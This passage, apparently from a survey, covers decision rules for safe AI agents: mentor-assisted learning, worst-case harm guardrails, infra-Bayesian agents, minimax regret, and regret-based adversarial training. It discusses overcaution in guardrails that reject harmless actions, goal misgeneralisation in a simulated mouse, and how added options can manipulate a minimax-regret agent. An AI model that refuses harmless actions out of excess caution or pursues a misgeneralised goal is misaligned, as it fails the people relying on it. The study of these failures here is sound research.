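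*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces Bayesian inference with the assumption that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, with a difference in risk of at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably also applies to a 3.1 mm spot.

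Plaut and colleagues prove that similarity alone isn't enough, because an agent that asks less and less often can have a near-certain chance of causing a catastrophe, even with a perfectly safe mentor. They divide a line of situations into sections, with the safe action in each section independent of the others. With $L$ = 1, suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent can ask 1,000 questions in a million steps. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it is wrong about half the time. A wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but after about 450,000 wrong guesses, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

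The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class of policies that is simple enough to be learned in settings where mistakes are harmless. It predicts the mentor's action with a standard learning method, and asks for help if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which it saw the mentor take that action. The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the damage each can do. As the planned number of steps grows, the total extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both shrink to zero.

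The 2025 paper extends this to Markov decision processes, where the agent also has to earn rewards. Over $T$ steps, its total shortfall against the mentor and its number of questions grow roughly in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, an agent that makes a million decisions would ask for help on about 3 percent of them if $n$ is 1, but on about 53 percent if $n$ is 10. With ten dimensions, it would need 10<sup>22</sup> decisions to bring the rate down to 10 percent.

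Plaut and colleagues accept that the method isn't practical yet. It assumes the agent can measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. The theorem also guarantees only that the agent will match the mentor's performance, whereas Kosoy's agent can learn to do better. The result is still valuable because it shows that an agent need not stay cautious forever, since it can learn from a mentor without trying the dangerous actions itself.

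### Cautious bounds on harm

A designer can also apply the worst case only to harm and use a different rule for rewards. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail that checks each action an agent proposes. The guardrail rejects the action if any sufficiently plausible theory of the world puts its probability of harm above a limit. They compare the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right. The committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than that expert's, whereas a majority vote could overrule the expert.

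The guardrail ranks theories by probability and keeps as plausible each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all the likelier ones. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the set at every step, so the set's highest estimate of harm never falls below the true theory's estimate. Unlike the simplest version of their result, this one doesn't require the observations to be independent.

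In the three-action table, a designer might count only losses of more than 100 points as harm. With α = 0.05, the guardrail then drops world 3 and permits Bold. With α = 0.005, it keeps world 3, where Bold is certain to cause harm, so it rejects Bold and permits the other two actions. An agent that maximises average payoff among the permitted actions then takes Careful. Given the same three worlds, maximin would pick Wait, because it tries to avoid even a one-point loss. But if the designer counted every loss as harm, the guardrail would reject Careful too.

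Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten levers that explodes and ends the game if it pays out too much. The agent had up to 25 turns to learn which levers paid well. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. It rejected few actions when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, its results were similar to those of a simpler guardrail that averaged the probability of harm over all the theories, so the worst-case bound, although it came with a proof, had no clear practical advantage in this test.

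They list excessive caution first among their open problems. However much data the agent has, some simple theory may fit the data and still predict that harmless actions will cause harm. They suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating that such actions are safe.

When doing nothing is also dangerous, a fixed limit on harm can rule out every option, as a strict precautionary principle does. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a guardrail that withholds a prediction if issuing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set threshold or more, compared with abstaining. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, the system could issue a prediction that raised the probability of harm from 1 to 2 percent, or from 50 to 67 percent. The guardrail therefore doesn't block a prediction merely because the situation is already dangerous. But it only limits the risk added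 by issuing a prediction, so it never requires the system to issue one that would prevent harm.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

Cohen and Hutter's agent and the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues both assume realizability, meaning that the truth is among the hypotheses they consider. A real agent can't expect this, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, illustrate this with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy comes from a certain class. A strategy that does well against every strategy in the class may lie outside the class. If Bob adopts one, Alice's assumption about him is false.

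An infra-Bayesian hypothesis therefore describes only part of the world. For example, a hypothesis about a sequence of digits might specify that the digits in even positions come from tosses of a biased coin, and leave those in odd positions open. Mathematically, the hypothesis is a set of environments, or of probability distributions over what the agent will observe, and Nature may pick any member. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but the people around it may react to its earlier behaviour in ways the robot can't predict. The robot can learn the probabilities and still prepare for anything the people might do.

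The agent gives each hypothesis $i$ a prior probability $p_i$ and evaluates a policy by its worst case within each hypothesis. It then averages over the hypotheses. In the notation used so far, the rule set out by Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, is

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_i p_i\min_{\mu\in\Psi_i}V_\mu(\pi),$$

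where $\Psi_i$ is the set of environments that hypothesis $i$ allows. If every set contains a single environment, this is the expected-value rule. If there is only one hypothesis, it is a worst-case rule over that hypothesis's set.

Suppose an agent facing the three-action table assigns a probability of 95 percent to a precise hypothesis and 5 percent to a vague one. Under the precise hypothesis, world 1 is ten times as likely as world 2, and world 3 is impossible. The vague hypothesis allows any of the three worlds.

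| | Precise hypothesis (average) | Vague hypothesis (worst case) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 5.82 | −1 | 5.48 |
| Bold | 9.27 | −200 | −1.19 |

The agent picks Careful. It would pick Wait only if the vague hypothesis had a probability above about 85 percent, whereas maximin over all three worlds picks Wait whatever that probability is.

If the vague hypothesis also includes a fourth world where every action loses 300 points, perhaps because a meteor strikes, all the actions tie under plain maximin. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the tie. The vague hypothesis now gives every action the same worst case, so it lowers all the scores equally, and the precise hypothesis alone determines the choice. The agent picks Bold. This avoids paralysis, but the agent is no longer protected against world 3, because the meteor is now the worst case for Bold too. The designer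 could restore the protection by giving world 3 its own hypothesis.

### Keeping to a plan after new evidence

Infra-Bayesianism also updates on observations in a way that prevents the reversals that occur under maximin expected utility. After an observation, the agent keeps the part of each distribution that fits what it saw, and adds the average payoff its plan would have earned if it had seen something else. Ordinary Bayesian updating discards this payoff because it doesn't affect a choice made with a single distribution, but with a set of distributions it can affect which one is the worst.

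For example, suppose the robot that saw a coloured flag, on a road that is clear two days in three, earns 1 point for a correct prediction and nothing for a wrong one. It plans to predict "clear" whatever it sees, and then sees a red flag.

If the robot still predicts "clear", it scores 2/3 under every distribution in the set, counting the points it would have earned had the flag been green. If it switches to "blocked", it could score 0, because red might always mean a clear road and green a blocked one. If it tosses a coin, it could score as little as 1/3. It therefore keeps to its plan, whereas the robot that discarded the other branch switched to tossing a coin.

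### What goes inside a set

Under this formula, the designer decides which uncertainties to assign probabilities and which to handle by assuming the worst case, and this decision can make the agent very cautious. Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on slot machines with two levers. In one test, the agent knew only that the first lever paid out between 30 and 70 percent of the time and the second between 40 and 80 percent, and that the exact rates could change at every step. The agent always pulled the second lever, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4 points. It would never switch, even if the first lever kept doing better, because an adversary might be trying to lure it there. An expected-value agent that considered all the allowed rates equally likely would also start with the second lever.

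In another test, one lever gave a reward 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. In risky worlds, pulling the better lever could also lose the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which lever was better, but it assumed the worst case about whether the world was safe or risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that assigned a probability to the world being risky.

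| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior (99%) | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, wrong prior (1%) | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior (1%) | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent had the advantage of not needing a good estimate of the risk. When most worlds were safe, however, its regret equaled that of pulling the worse lever 99 times. If each of the Bayesian agent's catastrophic runs included a single loss of 1,000 points, those losses would average 15 points across all its runs, so the infra-Bayesian agent's caution would have lost more points than it saved. A designer with some evidence about the share of risky worlds could treat "safe" and "risky" as separate hypotheses with their own probabilities. The agent would then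 behave like the Bayesian one and be just as vulnerable to a bad estimate.

### Why the worst case?

Some readers of the theory find its reliance on the worst case suspicious. Nothing seems to require it, and a version that assumed the best case might handle some of the same puzzles, with suitable changes elsewhere. Risk aversion doesn't seem enough to justify it, because people who dislike risk rarely plan for the worst possible outcome.

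Kosoy replies that the purpose of assuming the worst case is to obtain guarantees. Suppose the agent can learn which of its hypotheses hold, and the true world satisfies one of them. If the agent gives enough weight to the distant future, it will earn, on average, at least about as much as that hypothesis guarantees. Assuming the best case provides no such guarantee. Kosoy also mentions an unpublished theorem that designers can express almost any guarantee they might want in this form.

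This is a better argument for a worst-case choice rule than the comparison with cryptography, because the agent isn't limited to the weakest guarantee on its list. A world can satisfy several hypotheses at once, and Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret against all of them must do about as well as the most favourable true one allows. In the example of the two levers whose rates could change at every step, suppose the first lever's rate never falls below 60 percent and the agent's list includes that hypothesis. An agent with low regret will eventually average about 0.6 points instead of 0.4. Its caution then depends on how many useful regularities the designer has put on the list.

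### How fast such an agent can learn

Researchers have proved guarantees of this kind for repeated choices. In the setting that Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced, each hypothesis assigns a set of possible distributions to every action. In each round the agent picks an action, nature picks any distribution from the set for that action, and the agent sees the outcome. Regret has a special meaning here. Over $T$ rounds it is

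$$T\max_a v(a)-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right],$$

where $v(a)$ is the lowest average reward that the true hypothesis allows for action $a$, and $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$. The agent competes with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what nature will do. Appel and Kosoy chose this benchmark partly because a stricter one, the best action in hindsight, can lead to regret that grows exponentially with the length of each episode.

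For problems where rewards and constraints are linear, they prove that regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, halving when the number of rounds quadruples. They also prove a $\sqrt{T}$ bound for robust Markov decision processes that the agent plays in separate episodes, where the best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constant factors, a million episodes would bring the average shortfall down to 0.001 under the new bound and 0.01 under the old one. However, their method takes too much computation to be practical.

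Kosoy and Pathak found an efficiently solvable version of the linear problem, again with regret of about $\sqrt{T}$. They also showed that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so those probably have no efficient method. Their simplest learner keeps a deliberately narrow estimate of what nature can do and widens it only when the outcomes require it. It picks the action with the best worst case under that estimate, so it is pessimistic about nature's choices but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. This optimism makes it explore, which a maximin agent often doesn't do.

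### Traps and worlds outside the list

Optimism is safe in these problems because the agent's actions have no lasting effect on its options. The same actions are available in every round, with the same sets of possible results, and each episode of a Markov decision process starts afresh. Cohen and Hutter do not assume this. Their agent is never reset, and because its world may contain traps, it relies on its mentor to show it what is safe.

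Suppose a delivery robot works in a town beside a river and could never get out if it fell in. Cohen and Hutter's agent would probably avoid being the first to drive off the bank, but the proof requires one of its models to describe the town exactly, including pedestrians who are learning to predict the robot. An infra-Bayesian robot's hypotheses could leave the pedestrians' behaviour unspecified. But a learner like Kosoy and Pathak's might try the riverbank if one of its hypotheses predicted enough reward there, and the proof that it learns from such mistakes assumes that it can try again.

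## Minimising regret instead of maximising the worst payoff

Savage proposed minimax regret as a replacement for maximin, which can require an agent to ignore its evidence. An agent that follows minimax regret still plans for the worst case, but it compares each payoff with the best one available in the same world. This is enough to make it learn and experiment, though it creates problems that maximin doesn't have.

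### Why hopeless worlds stop mattering

The regret of a policy $\pi$ in world $w$ is

$$R_w(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V_w(\pi')-V_w(\pi).$$

If every policy gets the same payoff in some world, the two terms are equal and the regret is zero. All policies tied under maximin when it was possible that neither lever of a slot machine would ever pay. That world doesn't affect the choice under minimax regret, because no policy could have done better there. Regret is possible only in worlds where one lever pays more than the other.

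Adding the same amount to every payoff in a world also leaves the regrets unchanged. If the three-action table had a fourth world in which every action lost 300 points, maximin would rank the actions equally, but minimax regret would still pick Careful, with a largest regret of 4.

Edward Anderson and Stan Zachary give a practical example in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*. A planner deciding how much electricity generation to build may face a future in which the country also pays for a hydrogen network. If that future is the most expensive one, a planner who minimises the largest total cost will choose based only on small cost differences within that future. Regret leaves out the cost of the hydrogen network because that cost is the same whatever the planner builds.

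They also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost between 0 and 1. Minimising the largest cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the largest regret gave 0.329. An expected-value planner who knew the scenarios were equally likely would have averaged 0.325, so minimax regret came close without using the probabilities.

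Maximising the worst payoff and minimising the largest regret lead to the same choice if the best available payoff is the same in every world, as Manski (2025) notes in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*. Regret is then a constant minus the payoff, so each action's regret is largest in the world where its payoff is lowest.

### Learning from experience

If a maximin agent faces the three-action table for 100 days, always in the same unknown world, it waits every day. In world 1 that policy has a regret of 1,000 points. Trying Careful once and then taking the best action has a regret of 4 in world 1, 0 in world 2 and 1 in world 3. An agent that minimises its largest regret therefore experiments on the first day.

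Slot machines show how low regret can be when evidence is noisy. Suppose a machine has $K$ levers that each pay 0 or 1, the agent has $T$ pulls, and one lever pays more often than the others by a margin $\Delta$. Each pull of a worse lever loses $\Delta$ points on average. The agent needs roughly $1/\Delta^2$ pulls of each lever to detect the difference, so it loses about $K/\Delta$ points while learning. It also can't lose more than $\Delta T$ in total. Its regret is therefore roughly the smaller of these two amounts, and nature makes it largest by setting them equal:

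$$\Delta T=\frac{K}{\Delta}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta=\sqrt{K/T},\qquad \text{regret}\approx\sqrt{KT}.$$

If the margin is larger, the agent soon finds the best lever, and if it is smaller, the agent loses few points by choosing wrongly. This argument is informal, but researchers have proved that some methods keep regret within a constant multiple of $\sqrt{KT}$ for every combination of payout rates, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Ignoring constants, an agent with ten levers would lose about 0.01 points per pull over 100,000 pulls, and 0.001 over ten million.

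Minimax regret also uses trial data that maximin ignores. In a ten-patient trial of a new treatment against an existing one that cures 50 percent of patients, the minimax-regret rule is to adopt the new treatment after six or more successes, keep the old one after four or fewer, and split future patients equally between the two after five.

Manski has shown that regret in such a choice is the probability of picking the worse treatment multiplied by the resulting loss. The calculation for the ten-patient trial has the same pattern as the slot machine:

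| New treatment's true success rate | Average share of patients given the worse treatment | Loss per patient (percentage points) | Regret (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 45% | 2 | 0.9 |
| 62% | 23% | 12 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 40 | 0.04 |

The largest regret is about 2.7 points, compared with 50 points for never adopting the new treatment, since that treatment might work every time. The planner accepts that the average success rate could fall by 2.7 points if the new treatment is worse.

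More data lowers the largest regret. If neither treatment's success rate is known and a trial gives each treatment to 300 patients, the minimax regret rule is to choose whichever cured more people. The econometrician Jörg Stoye's 2009 results put this rule's largest regret at 0.694 percentage points. Formulas like Stoye's exist only for a few simple cases. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (Guggenberger and Huang, 2024) approximates the rules for other cases by simulating a repeated game between the planner and nature. They take turns, and each chooses the best response to the average of the other's earlier moves. In the 300-patient case, the program reproduced Stoye's figure in 51 minutes, although there were more than $10^{13,000}$ possible rules.

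Manski defends minimax regret by arguing that a policy whose largest regret is small is close to the best in every world. This argument is strong when the largest regret is 0.7 points, but much weaker when every policy has a large regret in some world, because the rule then only picks the policy with the least bad guarantee.

### How an unwanted option can change the choice

Suppose we add a fourth action, Wild, to the three-action table. Wild loses 300 points in worlds 1 and 2 and gains 20 in world 3. The best payoff in world 3 rises from 0 to 20, so every other action's regret in that world rises by 20.

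| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Largest regret | Largest regret without Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Careful | 4 | 0 | 21 | 21 | 4 |
| Bold | 0 | 2 | 220 | 220 | 200 |
| Wild | 310 | 304 | 0 | 310 | – |

The agent switches from Careful to Wait and gives up 5.75 points on average, although the payoffs of Careful and Wait haven't changed and it doesn't choose Wild. It does even worse if it can randomise between actions. It can then reduce its largest regret to about 19.4 at best, and to do so it has to take Wild about 3 percent of the time.

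The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954. He thought the presence of an undesirable strategy should not affect the choice among the others, a condition now known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, replies that Chernoff appealed only to intuition and never showed that minimising regret leads to worse results. Manski thinks an agent needs to choose reasonably from the options it has, and needn't be consistent with what it would have chosen from a different set.

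Another defence is that menus carry information. In Luce and Raiffa's 1957 example, a restaurant customer prefers chicken to steak, but orders steak on learning that the restaurant also serves frog's legs, because a kitchen that offers them probably has a good cook. This is a sensible reason to switch dishes, but it doesn't justify the switch to Wait, because the minimax-regret agent switches even if the existence of Wild isn't evidence of anything. If it were evidence for world 3, an expected-value agent would also raise its probability of world 3.

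However, its behaviour does look like a change of belief. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, point out that a minimax-regret policy maximises expected value under a least favourable prior, which depends on the available policies. In the three-action table, with random choice allowed, that prior gives world 3 a probability of about 2 percent, which rises to about 94 percent after the designer adds Wild.

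An agent may therefore find its plan unconvincing once it sees the data, because the plan is optimal for beliefs the agent doesn't hold. Lim and Park compare this to a regulator that publishes a rule for approving drugs and then rejects a drug that satisfies it. They propose criteria under which the plan remains optimal after every result, but these require the agent to assign probabilities to the data it might see.

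An added option can change the choice in this way only if it would be the best one in some world, as Wild is in world 3. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that minimax regret is therefore immune to the decoy effect, in which people favour a product more once a shop displays a slightly worse version of it.

But someone who can invent options can strongly influence the agent's choice. Anderson and Zachary prove that adding a suitable option can make any action the minimax-regret choice, provided that action is the only best one in some world. In the three-action table, this applies even to Bold. Adding an option that gains 210 points in world 1 and loses 200 in the other two worlds raises the largest regret to 210 for Wait and 204 for Careful, while Bold's stays at 200. The new option's largest regret is 204, so the agent picks Bold.

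Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret to help decide which network projects to start. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms could manipulate this kind of process by submitting proposals they don't expect to win. An AI agent that used minimax regret to choose among other parties' offers would have the same weakness.

A designer can't remove the problem by combining the regrets in some other way. Anderson and Zachary show that if a rule minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets, and a third option never affects how it ranks the other two, it must be equivalent to maximising expected value for some set of probabilities. Expected regret avoids the problem because

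$$\sum_w p(w)R_w(\pi)=\sum_w p(w)\max_{\pi'}V_w(\pi')-\sum_w p(w)V_w(\pi),$$

and the first term on the right is the same for every policy. Replacing the single distribution with a set of distributions brings the problem back. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example of a player who minimises the largest expected regret over such a set. She is indifferent between three actions, but once one of them is unavailable she strictly prefers one of the remaining two. Maximin expected utility doesn't have this problem, because its score for an action ignores the alternatives.

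Menu dependence can also give an agent cyclic preferences. Suppose A pays 2, 1 and 0 in three worlds, B pays 0, 2 and 1, and C pays 1, 0 and 2. In a choice between A and B, A falls short of the better option by at most 1 point and B by at most 2, so the agent takes A. In the same way, it takes B over C, and C over A. An agent that started with B and considered each trade separately could pay a small fee to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B again.

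The agent can avoid this by treating the whole series of trades as one policy, since keeping B gives the same result without the fees. Manski's defence also permits this approach, because possible future trades are part of the problem the agent faces. But the agent has to foresee the trades, which is harder for an agent that works for months among strangers than for a planner making a single decision.

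### Ties and forced coin tosses

Minimax regret can leave an agent with infinitely many optimal decision rules when even unlimited data wouldn't settle which action is better. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, José Luis Montiel Olea, Chen Qiu and Stoye study a government that must decide whether to adopt a policy tested only abroad. In the simplest case, the government has one foreign estimate with standard error $\sigma$, and the effect at home could differ from the true foreign effect by up to $k$ in either direction.

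If $k$ is less than about 1.25 times $\sigma$, the only minimax-regret rule is to adopt the policy when the estimate is positive. If $k$ is larger, there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules. Any of them that favours the policy more as the estimate rises must sometimes randomise, by giving the policy to a random share of the population or by tossing a coin.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 point and $k$ is 3. A government that adopted the policy whenever the estimate was positive could have a regret of about 1.74 points. This would happen if the foreign effect was slightly positive, so that the government usually adopted the policy, but the effect at home was strongly negative. Randomising reduces the largest regret to 1.5 points. But if the foreign estimate is 3 points, one optimal rule gives the policy to everyone, while another gives it to 92 percent of people.

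Anyone who cares only about the largest regret can pick either rule. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye suggest choosing the rule that randomises over the narrowest range of estimates, because officials may be reluctant to treat similar people differently. In this example, that rule randomises only when the estimate is between about −2.99 and 2.99.

Manski argues that splitting patients between treatments limits the damage if one turns out to be worse, and creates a randomised experiment that a planner can use when the next group of patients arrives. He acknowledges that many people object to treating equals unequally, but answers that everyone has the same chance of each treatment before assignment. These benefits are smaller for an agent that makes a single choice, because a coin toss doesn't spread the result over many people or provide a comparison to learn from.

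### Why traps make low regret impossible

The regret bounds for slot machines assume that the agent can pull a bad lever and try again. If a mistake can be permanent, no agent can guarantee low regret without help or prior knowledge.

The Heaven or Hell problem shows why. Picture it as two doors: one leads to a reward of 1 at every step, and the other kills the agent, which then gets 0 forever. In one possible world the left door is safe, and in the other the right door is. Whatever policy the agent follows, let $p$ be its probability of going through the left door and $q$ its probability of going through the right, so $p+q\le 1$. Over $T$ steps, its regret is at least $(1-p)T$ if the left door is safe and $(1-q)T$ if the right door is. The average of these two amounts is

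$$\frac{(1-p)T+(1-q)T}{2}\;\ge\;\frac{T}{2},$$

so at least one of them is $T/2$ or more.

The agent therefore can't guarantee an average regret per step below 0.5, however long it lives and however well it reasons. By the time it sees evidence of which world it is in, it can no longer use it. Waiting outside for no reward doesn't help, because its regret is then $T$ in both worlds.

Minimax regret still gives an answer here, which is to toss a coin and go in immediately. The answer is the same if waiting outside pays 0.4 points per step, because waiting then has a regret of $0.6T$, compared with $0.5T$ for the coin toss. An expected-value agent that thought both worlds equally likely would also go in, but it would stay outside if waiting paid even slightly more than 0.5 points per step.

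A method with a good regret bound for slot machines can be dangerous in a world with traps. Many standard methods begin by pulling every lever once, so if one of a hundred levers destroys the agent, the agent is certain to pull it.

A designer can get a useful guarantee by changing the problem. If a mentor knows which door is safe, the agent only has to ask once, and Kosoy's regret bound for worlds with traps relies on this kind of help. The designer can also compare the agent with someone who doesn't know which door is safe either. If both worlds are equally likely, nobody in that position can average more than $T/2$, so the coin toss is as good as any other choice. However, this comparison requires assigning probabilities to the two worlds.

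### Disasters and missed gains on one scale

Minimax regret counts a missed gain of 200 points the same as an avoidable loss of 200. Suppose Bold gains 250 points in world 1 instead of 10. The largest regrets are then 250 for Wait, 244 for Careful and 200 for Bold, so the agent picks Bold. It would do so even if world 3 had a probability of 90 percent and Bold lost about 157 points on average. A maximin agent would still pick Wait. A large possible gain can therefore lead a minimax-regret agent to take a gamble that most safety designers would refuse.

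A designer could prevent this by making the payoff for a disaster much worse, as Soares recommended for expected-value agents. For a regret-minimising agent, the penalty needed depends on the largest prize in any world on the list, not on probabilities. If Bold could gain 10,000 points in some world, a loss of 200, or even 9,000, would not deter the agent.

Regret also excludes losses that the agent could not have prevented. That is reasonable for choosing between actions, but it means that a limit on regret doesn't limit the total harm. If every action loses 300 points in world 4, a policy can have a maximum regret of 4 and still lose 300. The designer may also have had an option that the agent lacks, such as never switching the agent on. If that option would have prevented the loss, the loss was avoidable, but it still isn't counted in the agent's regret.

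Leaving out probabilities also makes the choice of scenarios more important. Anderson and Zachary prove that when a planner sets $n$ continuous quantities, and the costs satisfy certain mathematical conditions, at most $n+1$ scenarios determine the minimax answer, whether the planner uses costs or regrets. If a planner deciding only how much generating capacity to build drew up 50 scenarios, at most two of them would determine the answer. Making one of those slightly more extreme could change the answer, however unlikely that scenario was.

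A designer who worries mainly about disasters can first limit losses, as Bengio and colleagues' guardrail does, and then minimise regret. A limit of 100 points rules out Bold, leaving Wait and Careful. The agent picks Careful, whether or not it counts Bold's payoffs when calculating regret.

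## Training agents against adversaries that seek regret or low reward

Many AI agents learn their policies by trial and error in simulated worlds. An agent gets good at whatever those worlds reward, so choosing the worlds also means choosing a decision rule. Training in random worlds favours policies that do well on average, while training in worlds picked by an adversary favours policies that do well in the worst case. The adversary's objective determines whether "worst" means low reward or high regret.

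### Three ways to choose the practice worlds

Dennis and colleagues call this approach unsupervised environment design. The designer supplies a simulator with some settings left open, such as the wall positions in a maze, and a program fills them in during training. Researchers call each complete choice of settings a level, which corresponds to a world in a decision table.

| How the program picks levels | Usual name | Matching decision rule |
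|---|---|---|
| At random | Domain randomisation | Expected value with equal weights |
| To make the agent's reward as low as possible | Minimax adversary | Maximin |
| To make the agent's regret as large as possible | Regret-based design | Minimax regret |

Suppose an agent faces the three-action table, can't see which world it is in, and always learns the best response to the worlds it has been getting. If worlds are chosen uniformly at random, it learns Careful, which has the highest average reward. A reward-minimising adversary responds to Bold or Careful with world 3, so the agent learns to Wait. Waiting yields 0 in every world, so the adversary gains nothing by switching worlds, and the agent keeps waiting.

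A regret-seeking adversary also responds to Bold with world 3. Once the agent waits, the adversary switches to world 1, where waiting gives up 10 points. The agent then returns to Bold, and the cycle repeats. If each side instead responds to the average of the other's earlier moves, as in Guggenberger and Huang's simulated game, the agent ends up choosing Careful almost all the time. A training method therefore matches a decision rule only if the training converges.

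### A second agent that shows a level can be solved

To calculate regret, the adversary needs the best possible score in each level, which is usually unknown. PAIRED, the algorithm that Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates it with a second learner. The protagonist is the agent the designer wants to train, and the antagonist is its rival. Training repeats four steps:

1. The adversary builds a level.
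2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this estimate, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

The adversary gains nothing from a maze with no route to the goal, because both agents score zero, and it gains little from a maze that both solve easily. It gains the most from mazes that only the antagonist can solve, especially the easiest of these, because the agents score more for reaching the goal quickly. With a limit of 250 steps, a solution in 25 steps scores 0.91 and one in 125 steps scores 0.55. As the protagonist masters the easy mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones.

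The protagonist can train on ordinary reward instead of regret. The best possible score within a fixed level is constant, so reducing regret is the same as increasing reward. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) proves the equivalent result for motion planners whose regret is measured against a fixed reference planner. In the maze experiments, agents learned more complex behaviour when trained on reward than on regret, probably because the other agent's changing scores made the regret estimates noisy.

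Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED on human-designed mazes that the agents had never seen. The agents could see only a small patch of a maze at a time.

| Training levels | Success in "Labyrinth" | Success in "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| Regret-seeking (PAIRED) | 40% | 18% |
| Reward-minimising | 10% | 0% |
| Random | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 50 attempts, ten in each of five training runs, but the advantage over the other two methods is large. In another test, an adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The experimenters limited the adversary's strength for the first 300 rounds of training. When they removed the limit, the reward-minimising adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while the PAIRED adversary kept the task possible.

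PAIRED can also stall if an untrained adversary builds mostly impossible mazes, because neither agent scores and the adversary learns nothing about which levels produce regret. Dennis and colleagues saw signs of this when they had the adversary fill in the maze square by square. The agents learned to solve only routes of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 when the adversary chose where to place each object.

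### What minimising regret guarantees

Dennis and colleagues also proved that a minimax-regret policy succeeds in every level where success is possible, provided three conditions hold. Every result must count as either a success or a failure. The worst success must outscore the best failure by more than the range of scores within either class. There must also be at least one policy that succeeds in every level where success is possible.

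A policy that succeeds in every solvable level has a regret smaller than the gap in reward between success and failure. Its regret is only the difference between its success and a higher-reward success in a solvable level, or between its failure and a higher-reward failure in an unsolvable one. A policy that fails in a solvable level has a regret at least as large as the gap, so it can't minimize the maximum regret.

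Maximin has no such guarantee, since it may pick a policy that never succeeds to avoid losing a single point in a level where no policy can succeed. Maximizing expected value can also pick a policy that sometimes fails. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, scores of 75 or more are successes and scores of 0 or less are failures. A reliable policy scores 75 in each of five levels, while each of five risky policies scores 0 in one level and 100 in the other four. If the levels are weighted equally, each risky policy averages 80, so maximizing expected value picks one of them. Minimax regret picks the reliable policy because its regret is 25 in every level, while each risky policy has a regret of 100 in one level.

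But this example assumes the agent can't choose at random. An even mix of the five risky policies averages 80 in every level, so its largest regret is 20, and a minimax-regret agent would prefer the mix to the reliable policy even though the mix fails one time in five. If the designer scores failure below −25, the reliable policy has the higher average too.

The maze experiments didn't meet the theorem's conditions either. An agent scored between 0.1 and nearly 1 for reaching the goal, depending on its speed, and 0 for failing. A policy that always reached the goal at the last moment could therefore have a larger regret than one that failed only in the longest mazes.

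### When the wrong goal scores well enough

An agent can also learn to pursue the wrong goal competently because that goal and the right one led to the same behaviour in training, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In most of its training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always runs to that corner does as well as one that looks for the cheese, and only mazes with the cheese elsewhere can reveal the difference.

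Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are revealing, and training may stop at any policy whose average is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The corner-seeking mouse loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 point in revealing ones, so its average shortfall is at most

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 0+\alpha\cdot 1=\alpha.$$

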